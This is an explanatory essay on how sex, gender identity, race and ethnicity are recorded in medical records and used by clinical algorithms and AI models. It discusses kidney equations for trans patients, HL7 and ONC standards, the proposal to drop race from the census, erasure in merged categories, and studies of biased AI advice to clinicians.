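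*Unveiling Mechanisms Underlying Kidney Function Changes During Sex Hormone Therapy* (van Eeghen et al., 2025) measured kidney filtration before treatment and three months in. Filtration rose by 3.6% in 23 people on feminizing treatment and did not change in 21 people on testosterone. Combining the two sets of results gives a rough idea of how each setting performs. The table applies the average creatinine changes to two hypothetical 30-year-old patients whose scores were accurate before treatment.

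| Patient | Creatinine | Score before | Expected after | "Female" after | "Male" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans man | 0.80 → 0.95 | 102 | 102 | 83 | 110 |
| Trans woman | 0.90 → 0.85 | 118 | 122 | 94 | 120 |

"Male" comes closer for both the trans man and the trans woman. Always using birth sex would give the trans man the less accurate score, and always using gender identity would do the same to the trans woman. These figures are first-year averages from small groups, and the creatinine figure for trans men is uncertain enough that the true rise could be close to zero or twice as large. Muscle may also keep changing after the first year. Still, the averages give doctors good reason to calculate both scores when a decision depends on the result.

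Cystatin C, the protein that worked well as a replacement for the race correction, works less well here. An equation based on it can leave out sex, as Pottel and colleagues' does, but hormones seem to affect the protein too. In an earlier study (2023), van Eeghen and colleagues found that over a year, scores based on cystatin C rose by about 7 points in trans women and fell by about 6 in trans men, more than the changes in measured filtration would explain. For a trans patient near a threshold, the safest course is to measure filtration directly.

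### Separate fields for separate questions

The simplest remedy is to ask patients two questions, one about the sex on their original birth certificate and one about their current gender identity. The US National Academies recommended this in *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022). A patient who answers "female" to the first and "man" to the second is a trans man, whether or not he uses the word "trans" for himself.

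A single question about gender identity would miss many transgender patients. The code list from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets US standards for record software, includes both "Male" and "Transgender Male/Trans Man". A trans man can truthfully choose either. If he chooses "Male", he can't be distinguished from other men in the data unless the record also contains his birth sex.

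Because trans people are few, even rare mistakes by other patients can distort the method's results. Suppose 500 of 100,000 patients are trans, and 1 in 500 of the others answers one of the questions wrongly. Those 199 people would make up 28% of the patients who appear to be trans. The clinic can catch most of these mistakes by reading the two answers back to the patient. The method also can't identify intersex people, who need a separate question. Some patients won't want to reveal their birth sex, so they need an option to decline.

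A clinic that knows a patient's birth sex and gender identity still doesn't know which organs the patient has. In England, the health service automatically invites people for cervical screening if they are registered as female with their general practice. A trans man registered as male gets no invitation even if he has a cervix, while a trans woman registered as female gets one even though she never had a cervix. An organ inventory avoids both mistakes by recording whether a patient has each of several organs, such as the cervix, ovaries, breasts and prostate, so software can invite everyone with a cervix. It would also prevent needless reminders to women who have had their cervix removed. But somebody has to update the inventory after every relevant operation, and it contains nothing about hormones, so it can't be used to decide between 65 and 49.

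The standards organization HL7 developed a separate item for that kind of decision in its Gender Harmony model. According to the trade publication EHRIntelligence, the model has five elements: gender identity, name to use, pronouns, "recorded sex or gender" for what appears on documents such as insurance cards, and "sex for clinical use", which is based on observations such as hormone levels and a survey of organs. HL7 now calls the last element the sex parameter for clinical use. *Informatics group develops more gender inclusive model for medical records documentation* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2021) lists its possible values as female, male and "specified". "Specified" means that staff should check particular observations before deciding how to manage the patient.

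The parameter belongs to a particular test or order, not to the patient, and HL7 expects one person's orders and reports to carry different values. A doctor could send a trans woman's blood count to the laboratory with "female", so that the laboratory applies the range that suits her hormones, and mark the kidney test "specified" with a note about her treatment. This remedy is the most exact but takes the most work, because someone with clinical knowledge has to choose a value for each use. Many doctors will probably leave the parameter blank, and the software will then usually fall back on the old sex field.

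Separate fields also keep entries from being used in ways the person who made them never intended. HL7 warns of software that sends an administrative "gender" entry to a system that reads it as clinical information. EHRIntelligence reports that the results of such mix-ups include missed screening notices, wrong reference ranges on laboratory tests, and insurance claims denied because the hospital's entry didn't match the insurer's.

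### The reversal in the United States

The US government spent a decade adding these fields to health record software, then came to oppose them. Certification of this software is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified systems for some federal payment programs. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had one, according to ASTP/ONC's proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). From 2015, certified software had to be able to record sexual orientation and gender identity. A January 2024 rule added fields for sex parameter for clinical use, name to use, and pronouns. The rule did not require anyone to fill them in, as the agency stressed in its guidance.

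On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, making it US policy to recognize two sexes, male and female. The order also told agencies to withdraw policies and forms that promote what it calls "gender ideology". ONC responded in March with its *USCDI v3 Data Elements Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025). ONC promised not to act against certifiers who approved software without any of the five fields, and said the software needed only two codes for sex, female and male.

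ONC also revised the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), the standard list of items that record systems exchange. Its page *United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI)* says that version 3.1 removed or updated the entries for sex, sexual orientation and gender identity to comply with the order. In December 2025 the agency proposed to write all these changes into regulation. It justified the proposal mainly by the savings for developers and noted that Medicare's reporting measures don't depend on the fields, but it did not argue that clinicians could do without them.

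ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on October 28, 2026, seems to have left out the proposed changes to patient demographics and USCDI version 3.1. The proposal had a heading for each, but the final rule's table of contents has neither. This would fit with Landi's (2026) report, in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, that the agency significantly scaled back its plans. The proposal would have removed 34 certification criteria and revised seven, including patient demographics. The final version removed 14 and revised seven, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. These may not be the same seven, because ONC could have revised some criteria that it had planned to remove. The final rule did end the requirement that developers show clinicians how AI tools were trained,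 according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

If ONC did drop the demographics change, the regulation may now require more than ONC enforces. The regulation, which ONC reproduces in *§170.315(a)(5) Patient demographics and observations*, requires software to record gender identity, pronouns and the other fields. The 12-month enforcement notice should have lapsed in March 2026. But in its guidance on another certification criterion, ONC also tells developers that they no longer have to support the fields, and gives no end date. If that guidance still applies, a developer can probably leave the fields out without losing certification, even if the regulation still requires them.

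Hospitals can still ask patients about their gender and keep the answers. Software that already has the fields may well keep them, since removing them also costs money. More information will probably be lost when patients change hospitals, because the next hospital's system may have no field for it.

### Whether recording gender identity loses data on sex

There is a serious case for recording sex separately from gender identity, and it doesn't depend on hostility to trans people. Its fullest statement is the *Review of Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender* (2025), known as the Sullivan Review. Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, carried it out for the British government to examine how public bodies collect these data. The review found that many bodies had replaced questions about sex with questions about gender or had merged the two, so that nobody could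 recover either from the answers. It recommended that they record biological sex by default and ask about gender identity in a separate question.

The review was especially critical of the National Health Service, which let patients change the marker in their record on request and gave them a new NHS number when they did. Sullivan wanted the practice to end, arguing that it loses data on sex and puts patients at risk, for example when a trans man stops getting invitations to cervical screening.

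There are too few trans people to distort the figures for common conditions, but enough to distort them for conditions that are rare in one sex. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, about 0.5% of people who answered said their gender identity differed from their sex registered at birth. That figure may be too high, because some people with limited English seem to have misunderstood the question. Suppose, for example, that a disease affects 1,000 in 100,000 people born male and 10 in 100,000 people born female. If 250 of every 100,000 patients marked "female" are trans women who have kept the male risk, they add 2.5 cases to about 10, making the rate for women about 25% too high.

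The same arithmetic is also a problem for a database that records only birth sex. For a risk that depends on how people live and how others treat them, such as suicide, the database would group trans women with other people born male and hide the difference in risk between them.

Albert and Delano argue that birth sex has never captured medically relevant information very well. A doctor usually needs to know about an organ, a hormone level or muscle mass, and can only guess at these from birth sex. That is a good reason to record more than birth sex, but not to stop recording it. Few health services have organ inventories, and until they do, recording birth sex would identify most of the trans men who now miss screening.

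The remaining objection is privacy. If birth sex appears at the top of every record, any receptionist who opens a trans patient's record learns that the patient is trans, and some patients may avoid care as a result. This is a reason to restrict who sees the entry. Software could use birth sex to send screening invitations without displaying it at the front desk, where staff need to know only the patient's name and how to address them.

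Sullivan and her critics are closer on data collection than the dispute suggests, since the two-question method records sex separately, as she wants, and lets trans patients state their gender identity. They disagree over which answer a hospital should show by default and whether a patient may change it. On Sullivan's own argument, the American approach is a mistake, because a trans patient whose record has no gender identity field can only change the sex field if he wants staff to address him correctly, which mixes the two kinds of information again.

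## Groups that medical categories leave out

A sex field with two options leaves out nonbinary patients, and lists of races leave out many more people. An Iranian American who fills in a form based on the 1997 US standard can tick "White", tick "Other" if the form has that option, or skip the question. In each case, people who later study the hospital's data will not see that she is Iranian, which is a form of erasure.

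### What counts as erasure

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-part definition to separate erasure from ordinary omission. A hospital that doesn't report its results by blood group, for example, omits information without erasing anyone. Under the paper's definition, erasure occurs when a system's output plays something down, compared with a better output that would do less to continue an unjust pattern. The table applies the six parts to an invented case in which a doctor's note describes a patient as Samoan and a program that summarizes the note writes "Asian".

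| Part | What an auditor has to specify | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the system erases | The patient's Samoan identity |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The summary |
| Base knowledge | The information that the output should reflect | The doctor's note |
| Background conditions | Patterns that ought not to continue | US statistics merged Pacific Islanders with Asians for decades |
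| Alternative | A better output | A summary that says "Samoan" |
| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | It replaces a specific group with a larger one |

Responsibility for an omission depends on the base knowledge. If the note never mentioned Samoa, the summary erased nothing, and an auditor should examine the form or the doctor instead. Liu and colleagues focus on system outputs, but they accept that erasure can also happen when people select or label training data, so their definition can be extended to hospital records.

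One summary is enough to establish erasure here, because the auditor can compare it with the note. The vignette tests needed hundreds of invented patients, because one patient who isn't Samoan doesn't show erasure. Most research on erasure also looks for patterns across many outputs, but Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to look for single cases too.

The definition's weak point is that judging background conditions is a moral matter, so people who disagree about which patterns are unjust will disagree about what counts as erasure. Liu and colleagues want auditors to make that judgment openly. They criticize an earlier study of "geographic erasure", which measured how often a model completed "I am from" with each country's name and compared the result to that country's share of the world's English speakers, because it was unclear why the two should match.

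### Absence, absorption and under-sampling

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) describes two ways a system can leave a group out. It may not represent the group at all, as when a language model never generates a fictional Native American patient. Or it may represent the group's members with the features of another group, usually a dominant one, as when a hospital records Iranian Americans as white. Engelmann and Susser use "erasure" only for the second, but Katzman and colleagues' definition covers both.

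When a group is absorbed into a broader category, its omission is harder to notice than a blank race field, because an entry of "White" for an Iranian patient looks complete.

Under-sampling, where a group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population, is a different problem from lacking a category. A hospital in Honolulu could treat thousands of Samoan patients and record them all as "Asian". It would have plenty of data on Samoans but no way to identify it, and recruiting more patients wouldn't help. The 2020 US census did have a category for Native Americans, but the Census Bureau estimates that it missed more than 5% of those living on reservations, an undercount that adding another checkbox wouldn't have fixed.

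### From a missing category to a missing test result

A patient whose group isn't on the form often ends up under "Other", along with people from unrelated groups that the form also leaves out. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that many Latinos came to prefer "Some other race" on the census because the question about race did not list Hispanic as an option.

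Analysts merge small categories, often for good reasons, because a rate based on a handful of patients is unreliable and members of a very small group can be identified. But they merge them inconsistently. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites a review of 60 papers from an algorithmic fairness conference. Those papers used 14 different racial schemes, none of which matched the US census standards. The article also cites evidence that small changes in the definition of a group can double the measured disparity.

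Some researchers go further and drop patients who don't fit. Adam and colleagues, for example, studied only nursing notes on patients who had reported their race as Black or white. That suits a comparison of two groups, but if a developer trims training data this way, the model is trained on no one else's data. If the developer merges groups instead, and the model doesn't use race as an input, it learns from the same patients as before, and the group disappears only from the test results.

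Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients who have a disease, all recorded as "Asian". The model misses 10% of cases among 900 of them, who are Asian American, and 40% among the other 100, who are Pacific Islanders. The hospital sees only the average:

$$\frac{900 \times 10\% + 100 \times 40\%}{1{,}000} = \frac{90 + 40}{1{,}000} = 13\%$$

If the model also misses 13% of cases in white patients, it passes a test for equal error rates. An update could even look like an improvement while making the model worse for Pacific Islanders. If the other group's miss rate fell to 8% and Pacific Islanders' rose to 50%, the model would miss 72 + 50 = 122 cases, and the average would fall to 12.2%.

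Results for small groups can still be worth reporting, because a test can detect a large failure in quite a small group as long as the hospital hasn't merged that group with others first. If the test included only 20 Pacific Islanders and the model missed eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 19% to 64%. That range is wide, but all of it lies above the model's 10% miss rate among Asian Americans. With two misses in five patients, the interval would run from 5% to 85%, which is nearly useless.

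### What merged categories hide

The category "Asian American" hides differences in diabetes rates. In *Prevalence of Diabetes by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, Cheng, Kanaya and colleagues (2019) estimated that 19.1% of Asian American adults had diabetes, diagnosed or undiagnosed. The rate was 14.0% for people of East Asian origin, 22.4% for Southeast Asians and 23.3% for South Asians. A doctor who relied on the overall figure would overestimate the risk for a Japanese American patient and underestimate it for an Indian American one. Reporting results for smaller groups separately, as Cheng and colleagues did, is called disaggregation.

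Federal statistics grouped Pacific Islanders with Asians until 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). Pacific Islanders have had their own category since then, but clinics often don't use it correctly. Ouyang and colleagues found that the clinics' entries hid most of the gap in diabetes between Pacific Islanders and white patients.

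Medical data often undercount Native Americans because many of them report more than one race. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 5.9 million of them also reported another race. A table that puts all of these 5.9 million people in a "multiracial" row leaves only 3.7 million in the Native American row. The health differences at stake are large. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* gives an overdose death rate of 65 per 100,000 for American Indian and Alaska Native adults, compared with 33 for white adults. The true gap is probably larger, because death certificates often record Native Americans as white.

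The multiracial row isn't very informative either, because a patient with Black and white parents and one with Korean and white parents may have little in common medically. The size of the group also depends on how officials count it. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the number of Americans with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to changes in how it asked the question and coded the answers. The clinics in Ouyang and colleagues' study recorded hardly any patients as multiracial.

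Nobody is sure how many people of Middle Eastern or North African origin live in the United States. Pew Research Center estimates from November 2026 range from 3.1 million to 5.2 million. The old federal standard counts them as white, so differences in their health are almost impossible to see in national figures. Even the higher estimate is less than 3% of the roughly 200 million Americans whom the census counts as white. If a disease were twice as common among them as among other white people, the overall white rate would rise by less than 3%, for example from 10% to under 10.3%.

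No list of categories can include everyone. "Asian" can be split into "South Asian", then "Indian", then "Gujarati", and each split leaves fewer patients per group. Accuracy alone doesn't show where to stop, and Engelmann and Susser doubt that it could, because the boundaries of social groups shift and members disagree about them. They propose asking whether a depiction lets people take part in society as equals. In medicine, that would favor splitting a category when merging groups hides a difference that should change how doctors treat people, or continues an old refusal to recognize a group. The difference in diabetes between South and East Asians clearly meets this standard, but many finer distinctions won't.

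### Audits that repeat the omission

An audit can find problems only in the groups it tests. Docking and colleagues, for example, reused the racial categories from the earlier GPT-4 study, so they could not tell whether their models ever wrote about Native American or multiracial patients.

To find out how widespread such gaps are, Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI published between 2020 and 2024 and recorded which groups each compared.

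| Characteristic | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Sex | 49 |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 |
| Age | 26 |
| Region or nationality | 7 |
| Insurance | 6 |
| Income | 5 |
| Education | 5 |
| Handedness | 1 |
| Disability | 0 |
| Limited English | 0 |

None of the studies compared disabled with non-disabled people, although one compared left-handed with right-handed people. A few did group patients by a disabling condition such as Parkinson's disease. Mahamadou and colleagues suggest that a lack of data may explain why no study made the broader comparison. Medical records list diagnoses but often don't show whether a patient has trouble seeing, walking or using a phone.

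The review probably makes the field look better than it is, because its search required the phrase "bias mitigation" and so found work by researchers who were already thinking about bias. It also doesn't break down race any further, so a study that compared white patients with everyone else counts towards the 47 just as one with ten categories does. The total is therefore little help in working out how many studies tested a model on Pacific Islanders.

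Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals to find out which groups the usual lists miss, and identified 11 groups at risk. One tool predicts which patients are likely to be readmitted within 30 days of going home. A patient pointed out that people who don't read English well may misunderstand their discharge instructions or pick up the wrong medicines, a problem that a comparison by race and sex could easily miss.

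Several of the 11 groups are clinical, such as patients on dialysis, whose test results fluctuate. Developers should check that a model works for them, but failing to check is erasure in Liu and colleagues' sense only if it continues an unjust pattern, and there is no evidence in the interviews that it does. People with limited English are a stronger case of erasure, since health systems have long treated English as the default.

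### The federal race and ethnicity standard

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the first version of the federal standard in 1977, with four races. Officials were to put people of mixed descent in the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service), so other people's opinion decided their race. The 1997 revision made people's own answers the preferred method but still allowed officials to judge by observation where that was "more practical".

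The 2024 revision addresses several of the omissions described above. It adds the Middle Eastern or North African category, combines race and ethnicity in one question, and requires agencies to collect data in more detailed categories by default. However, agencies can get an exemption if the extra detail isn't worth the burden or threatens people's privacy, according to the American Hospital Association's *OMB releases updated standards* (2024). Privacy exemptions are most likely to affect the smallest groups, because their members are the easiest to identify.

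The combined question is meant to reduce the number of people who end up under "Some other race". A letter published by the League of Women Voters cites a 2015 Census Bureau test of about 1.2 million homes, in which a combined question with detailed checkboxes reduced such answers to about 1%. The Dominican patient could tick only "Hispanic or Latino". Michigan Public reports that some researchers worry this could blur the figures on Afro-Latinos. A Black Dominican who ticks only that box is not counted in the data on Black Americans. The form lets people tick several boxes, so the size of this problem depends on how many Afro-Latinos do.

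The new standard has been slow to reach forms. OMB (2024) gave agencies until March 28, 2029, to comply. OMB (2025) moved that deadline to September 28, 2029, and OMB (2026) extended the deadline for submitting their plans by a year, to March 2027. The standard may also change. A White House official said in 2025 that the administration was reconsidering the revisions, as conservative critics had asked. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 agenda reported concerns that the data "could be skewed to bolster progressive political agendas".

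In May 2026, the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that advocates had been cautiously optimistic because only a month earlier the bureau had pointed reporters to a blog post that confirmed the plan.

Hospitals can adopt the new categories before the government does, but the categories will be less useful to them. A hospital that adds a box for Middle Eastern patients can count how many of them have diabetes. To tell whether Middle Eastern people are missing from its clinics, it also needs to know how many live nearby, and that number normally comes from the census.

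### The proposal to stop asking about race in the census

The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a proposed rule published on September 10, would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The census has asked about race in some form since 1790.

The bureau argues mainly from the Constitution that the census exists to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and that this count should be "colorblind", undistorted by questions about "immaterial personal characteristics". Schneider (2026), in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*, reports the bureau's two practical reasons from the same notice: the questions put people's privacy at risk, and dropping them would raise response rates. The bureau also expects to rely more on existing government records and would keep asking about race in the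 American Community Survey.

Critics reply that the survey can't replace the census. Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) quotes Lowenthal, a census consultant, who says the survey isn't meant to count the population and that the census provides the benchmark. Health statistics need that benchmark to compare death rates between groups. In 2023, heart disease killed about 520,000 white Americans and 85,000 Black Americans, but dividing by each group's population shows that the death rate was 21% higher among Black Americans, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Some tribal health grants also depend on the census count of American Indians and Alaska Natives.

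The ACLU (2026) argues that the government needs census data on race and ethnicity to enforce the Voting Rights Act and other civil rights laws. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organization, says the proposal to stop collecting the data would make Latinos "less visible". The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) warns of significant costs for companies that use market research.

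The bureau's best argument is that a shorter form could persuade more people to answer, including in communities that the census has undercounted. But this would reduce under-sampling while introducing erasure, because the census would count more Native Americans without recording that they are Native American. The privacy argument is harder to accept because the administration had banned the bureau's newer privacy protections that summer, as Schneider notes.

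Relying on federal records instead of people's own census answers would cause the most trouble for the groups that medical data already leave out. Civil rights advocates told Contreras that this approach would let the government decide people's race for them. Federal records may well be more accurate than clinics' records, since they include answers from earlier censuses. But they contain no such answers for children born after 2020, and no earlier census had a Middle Eastern or North African box. The Census Bureau hasn't said whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030. Hospitals that impute race would also have problems, because the usual method uses surname and neighborhood tables from the census.

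Liu and colleagues' definition helps explain why the two sides don't address each other's arguments. The bureau sees sorting citizens by race as the pattern that should end, so it prefers a form that doesn't ask about race. The critics see the neglect of racial inequality as that pattern, so they consider the same form erasure. For medicine, the critics have the better argument, because differences in death rates continue whether or not anyone measures them.

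By late October 2026, the bureau had received more than 108,000 comments. An outside analysis of 52,424 of them found that 86% opposed the proposal, though commenters aren't a representative sample. The comment period closed on November 2. Eleven days later, Don Graves and Robert Santos, two former officials responsible for the census, were still arguing against the rule in *New U.S. census rule could damage electoral democracy* (2026). The bureau doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. It must give Congress a list of question topics by April 1, 2027. A new president could reverse the decision in 2029.

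### Groups that prefer not to be counted

Some people stay out of the data on purpose. Before the 2020 census, ThinkProgress quoted a respondent who told a Census Bureau researcher that the possibility of immigration officers getting census answers "terrifies me". Federal law forbids the bureau to hand over individual answers, but group totals can also be used to cause harm. During the Second World War, the bureau gave the army neighborhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army round them up. In 2002 and 2003, it gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans, some of them by zip code. A Middle Eastern or North African category would let researchers study the health of people in that group, but it would also make such counts easier to produce.

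Others object to losing control over how researchers use their data. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, who understood that it was for diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and their findings about its origins contradicted the tribe's own account. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the blood. Indigenous organizations have since written principles for governing their own data.

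If a tribe refuses to take part in a study, a model trained on that study may work badly for the tribe's members. That is a harm, but it isn't erasure, because the tribe withheld the information and nobody can expect the model to reflect it. Taking the data anyway would continue an older injustice. Developers should still warn the tribe's members that nobody has tested the model on people like them.

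It is less clear who can refuse on behalf of a group. A tribe has a government that can decide for its members, even if some of them disagree. Iranian Americans have no such body, so each patient decides alone, and each decision affects the rest of the group. In the earlier example, 20 patients were enough to show that the model was failing Pacific Islanders. If 15 of them had declined to give their race, the remaining five would have been too few to show this. The 15 might have had good reasons, and the hospital shouldn't guess their race. It can record that they declined, which at least distinguishes them from patients whom nobody asked.

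## Whether a skewed depiction harms patients

GPT-4 made 97% of its invented sarcoidosis patients Black, but an invented patient can't come to harm. Showing that such output harms real people takes an argument with four premises:

1. An AI system or a medical record depicts a group in a certain way.
2. Clinicians, patients or other models take in the depiction.
3. The depiction changes what they believe, feel or decide.
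4. That change is a harm even when nobody withholds a service.

Researchers have found plenty of evidence for the first premise by counting invented patients or comparing records with patients' own answers. Their work provides little evidence about the other three.

The fourth premise distinguishes representational harm from allocative harm. It matters when a doctor thinks less of a patient but treats her exactly as before.

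### Whether harm requires an effect

Most definitions of representational harm don't mention changes in people's mental states. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) surveyed the types of harm that researchers had listed and found that all but one, denial of self-identification, referred to observable behavior such as demeaning language or discrimination.

Critics object that inferring harm from a skewed depiction implies that people who see a group linked with something bad will come to believe the link, although people also reason critically and have their own experience. They also object that this approach leaves unclear whether a biased output causes inequality or merely reflects it.

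Chien and Danks propose that representational harm is a change in how someone thinks or feels, if that change could lead to physical, psychological or social harm. On this view, behavior is only evidence of the harm. In one of their examples, an algorithm labels a loan applicant a credit risk, but she still gets the loan. She has lost no money, though she may think worse of herself. A patient is in much the same position if she gets the right treatment and then reads in her chart that she is unreliable.

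Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these effects, including stress, social anxiety and regret over decisions. But Chien and Danks accept that surveying users after every exchange would be impractical, and they expect that developers will often infer changes in users' mental states from behavior instead. Developers would then collect much of the same data as before.

The definition also doesn't say what harm is, so we can't use it alone to decide which changes "could lead to harm." In medicine, some changes of belief are improvements. A doctor who learns from a model that hypertension is more common among Black Americans has changed how she thinks about a group, and her new belief is true. Chien and Danks argue that a negative association isn't always wrong. Their example is an algorithm that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy, which could help governments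 design better policy. Anyone who claims harm therefore has to say what was bad about the change, for instance that the new belief is false or that a patient suffers because of it.

On a rival view, none of this needs measuring because the wrong lies in the disrespect itself. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has argued similarly about discrimination that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, whether or not they feel demeaned. Suppose the Dominican patient had never opened his record, and every later doctor had ignored the word "noncompliance". He would have lost nothing, but his physician would still have blamed him for missing treatment he couldn't afford, and he seems to have been owed better.

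Corvi and colleagues take a position between these two. They define the harm as the entrenchment of an unjust hierarchy, which they treat as an effect that nobody has to observe. They start from speech act theory, which separates what people do by speaking from what happens as a result. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and the arrival of the salt is an effect. Corvi and colleagues call entrenchment a "first-order" effect because it comes with the output itself, while changes in people's beliefs and feelings can also come later.

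That is hard to accept for text that nobody reads. Docking and colleagues had two models write 36,000 vignettes. If a program tallied most of them and no person read them, those vignettes can't have entrenched much. This case is also a problem for the disrespect view, as is the fact that software has no attitude towards patients. Defenders of that view can reply that the hospital or developer shows the disrespect by putting the software in front of patients without checking it.

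That reply works for systems in use, and the disrespect view accounts well for wrongs to a particular person, such as assigning her a race without asking. But a hospital can't use that view to determine which of two skewed systems does more damage. Showing that a depiction harms patients, as opposed to wronging them, requires evidence of its effects.

### Effects on clinicians

Clinicians read what other clinicians write. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that stigmatizing terms in a record can be copied forward and seen by many providers. Much less is known about who reads generated teaching cases. The vignette studies tested models, not students, so the claim that skewed cases affect doctors' beliefs is an inference. An experiment could test it by giving one group of students balanced cases and another skewed ones, then asking both to diagnose the same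 new patients.

The best experiment on biased AI and clinicians tested a slightly different question. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes how 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random, so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and a Black man to another.

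Some participants decided without AI. Others also saw the output of a language model, and for some of them the researchers had deliberately trained the model to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The output was either a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or a flag that marked the call for risk of violence without recommending a response.

The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means they were equally likely to call the police for both groups.

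| Comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men vs white men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Muslim men vs men of unstated religion | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

If clinicians would call the police for 20% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call the police for about 28% of Black men in the same situation. The advice was randomly assigned, so the biased recommendations must have caused the difference. Medical training gave little protection, since the odds ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72.

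The flag is more relevant to the argument about depiction, though, because it portrays a man as possibly violent without recommending a response. It had no detectable effect, but the interval for Black men extends to 1.65, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as that of the recommendations.

The clinicians did respond to the unbiased model, and their odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 1.57 when it flagged a call. With the biased model, the factor was 0.87, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, this supports Chien and Danks's point that people don't simply absorb what a system presents to them.

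The experiment may understate the clinicians' own prejudice. The summaries stated race openly, which could have made participants more careful, and a name or photograph might have produced a different baseline. All the patients were men, and participants chose between calling an ambulance and calling the police, so the results may not apply to women or to decisions about drugs or scans.

Stronger evidence that description alone can affect care comes from human-written notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which physicians who read stigmatizing notes managed patients less aggressively than physicians who read neutral ones. Each of those notes described one patient, whereas a depiction of a whole group would have to affect care by influencing what the reader believes about its members.

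In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) studied false beliefs about race among 222 white medical students and residents at an American university. The trainees read two invented cases, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended medication. They also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. About half the trainees rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. The most common false belief was that Black people have thicker skin, which 42% of second-year students and 25% of residents accepted.

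The scale had no midpoint, so trainees who didn't know whether a statement was true still had to lean toward true or false, which may have inflated the figure of half. On average, trainees accepted 11.55% of the false statements.

Trainees who held more false beliefs than average (by one standard deviation) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations for the Black patient. Those who held fewer than average (by the same margin) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no racial bias in their treatment recommendations. The differences in pain ratings roughly cancelled out, so the sample as a whole showed no significant racial gap in those ratings.

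This is a correlation, since the researchers measured the trainees' beliefs and didn't assign them. A general lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected the ratings of both patients. Something else about the trainees could still account for both their beliefs and their ratings. The study doesn't show where the beliefs came from, so it isn't direct evidence about AI.

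Hoffman and colleagues review earlier research in which racial attitudes mostly did not predict who underestimated Black patients' pain. A doctor who bears Black patients no ill will can apparently still harm them by acting on a false belief about their skin or nerves. This is a reason to take a model's false generalizations seriously even when their tone is neutral.

### Effects on patients

Patients may avoid care because of how they are depicted. Researchers have studied this most in transgender and non-binary people, who are misgendered when staff use the wrong name, title or pronoun.

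In *Healthcare experiences of LGBTQ+ people*, 38.7% of non-binary respondents said that hospital staff had misgendered them, compared with 1.1% of cisgender respondents (people whose gender matches their sex assigned at birth, all of them sexually diverse in this survey). Only 9.4% of the non-binary respondents trusted the health system, compared with 43.0% of the cisgender group. Misgendering may not explain this difference in trust, because being denied care is at least as good a reason for distrust, and hospital staff had denied care to 20.8% of the non-binary respondents and 5.4% of the cisgender ones.

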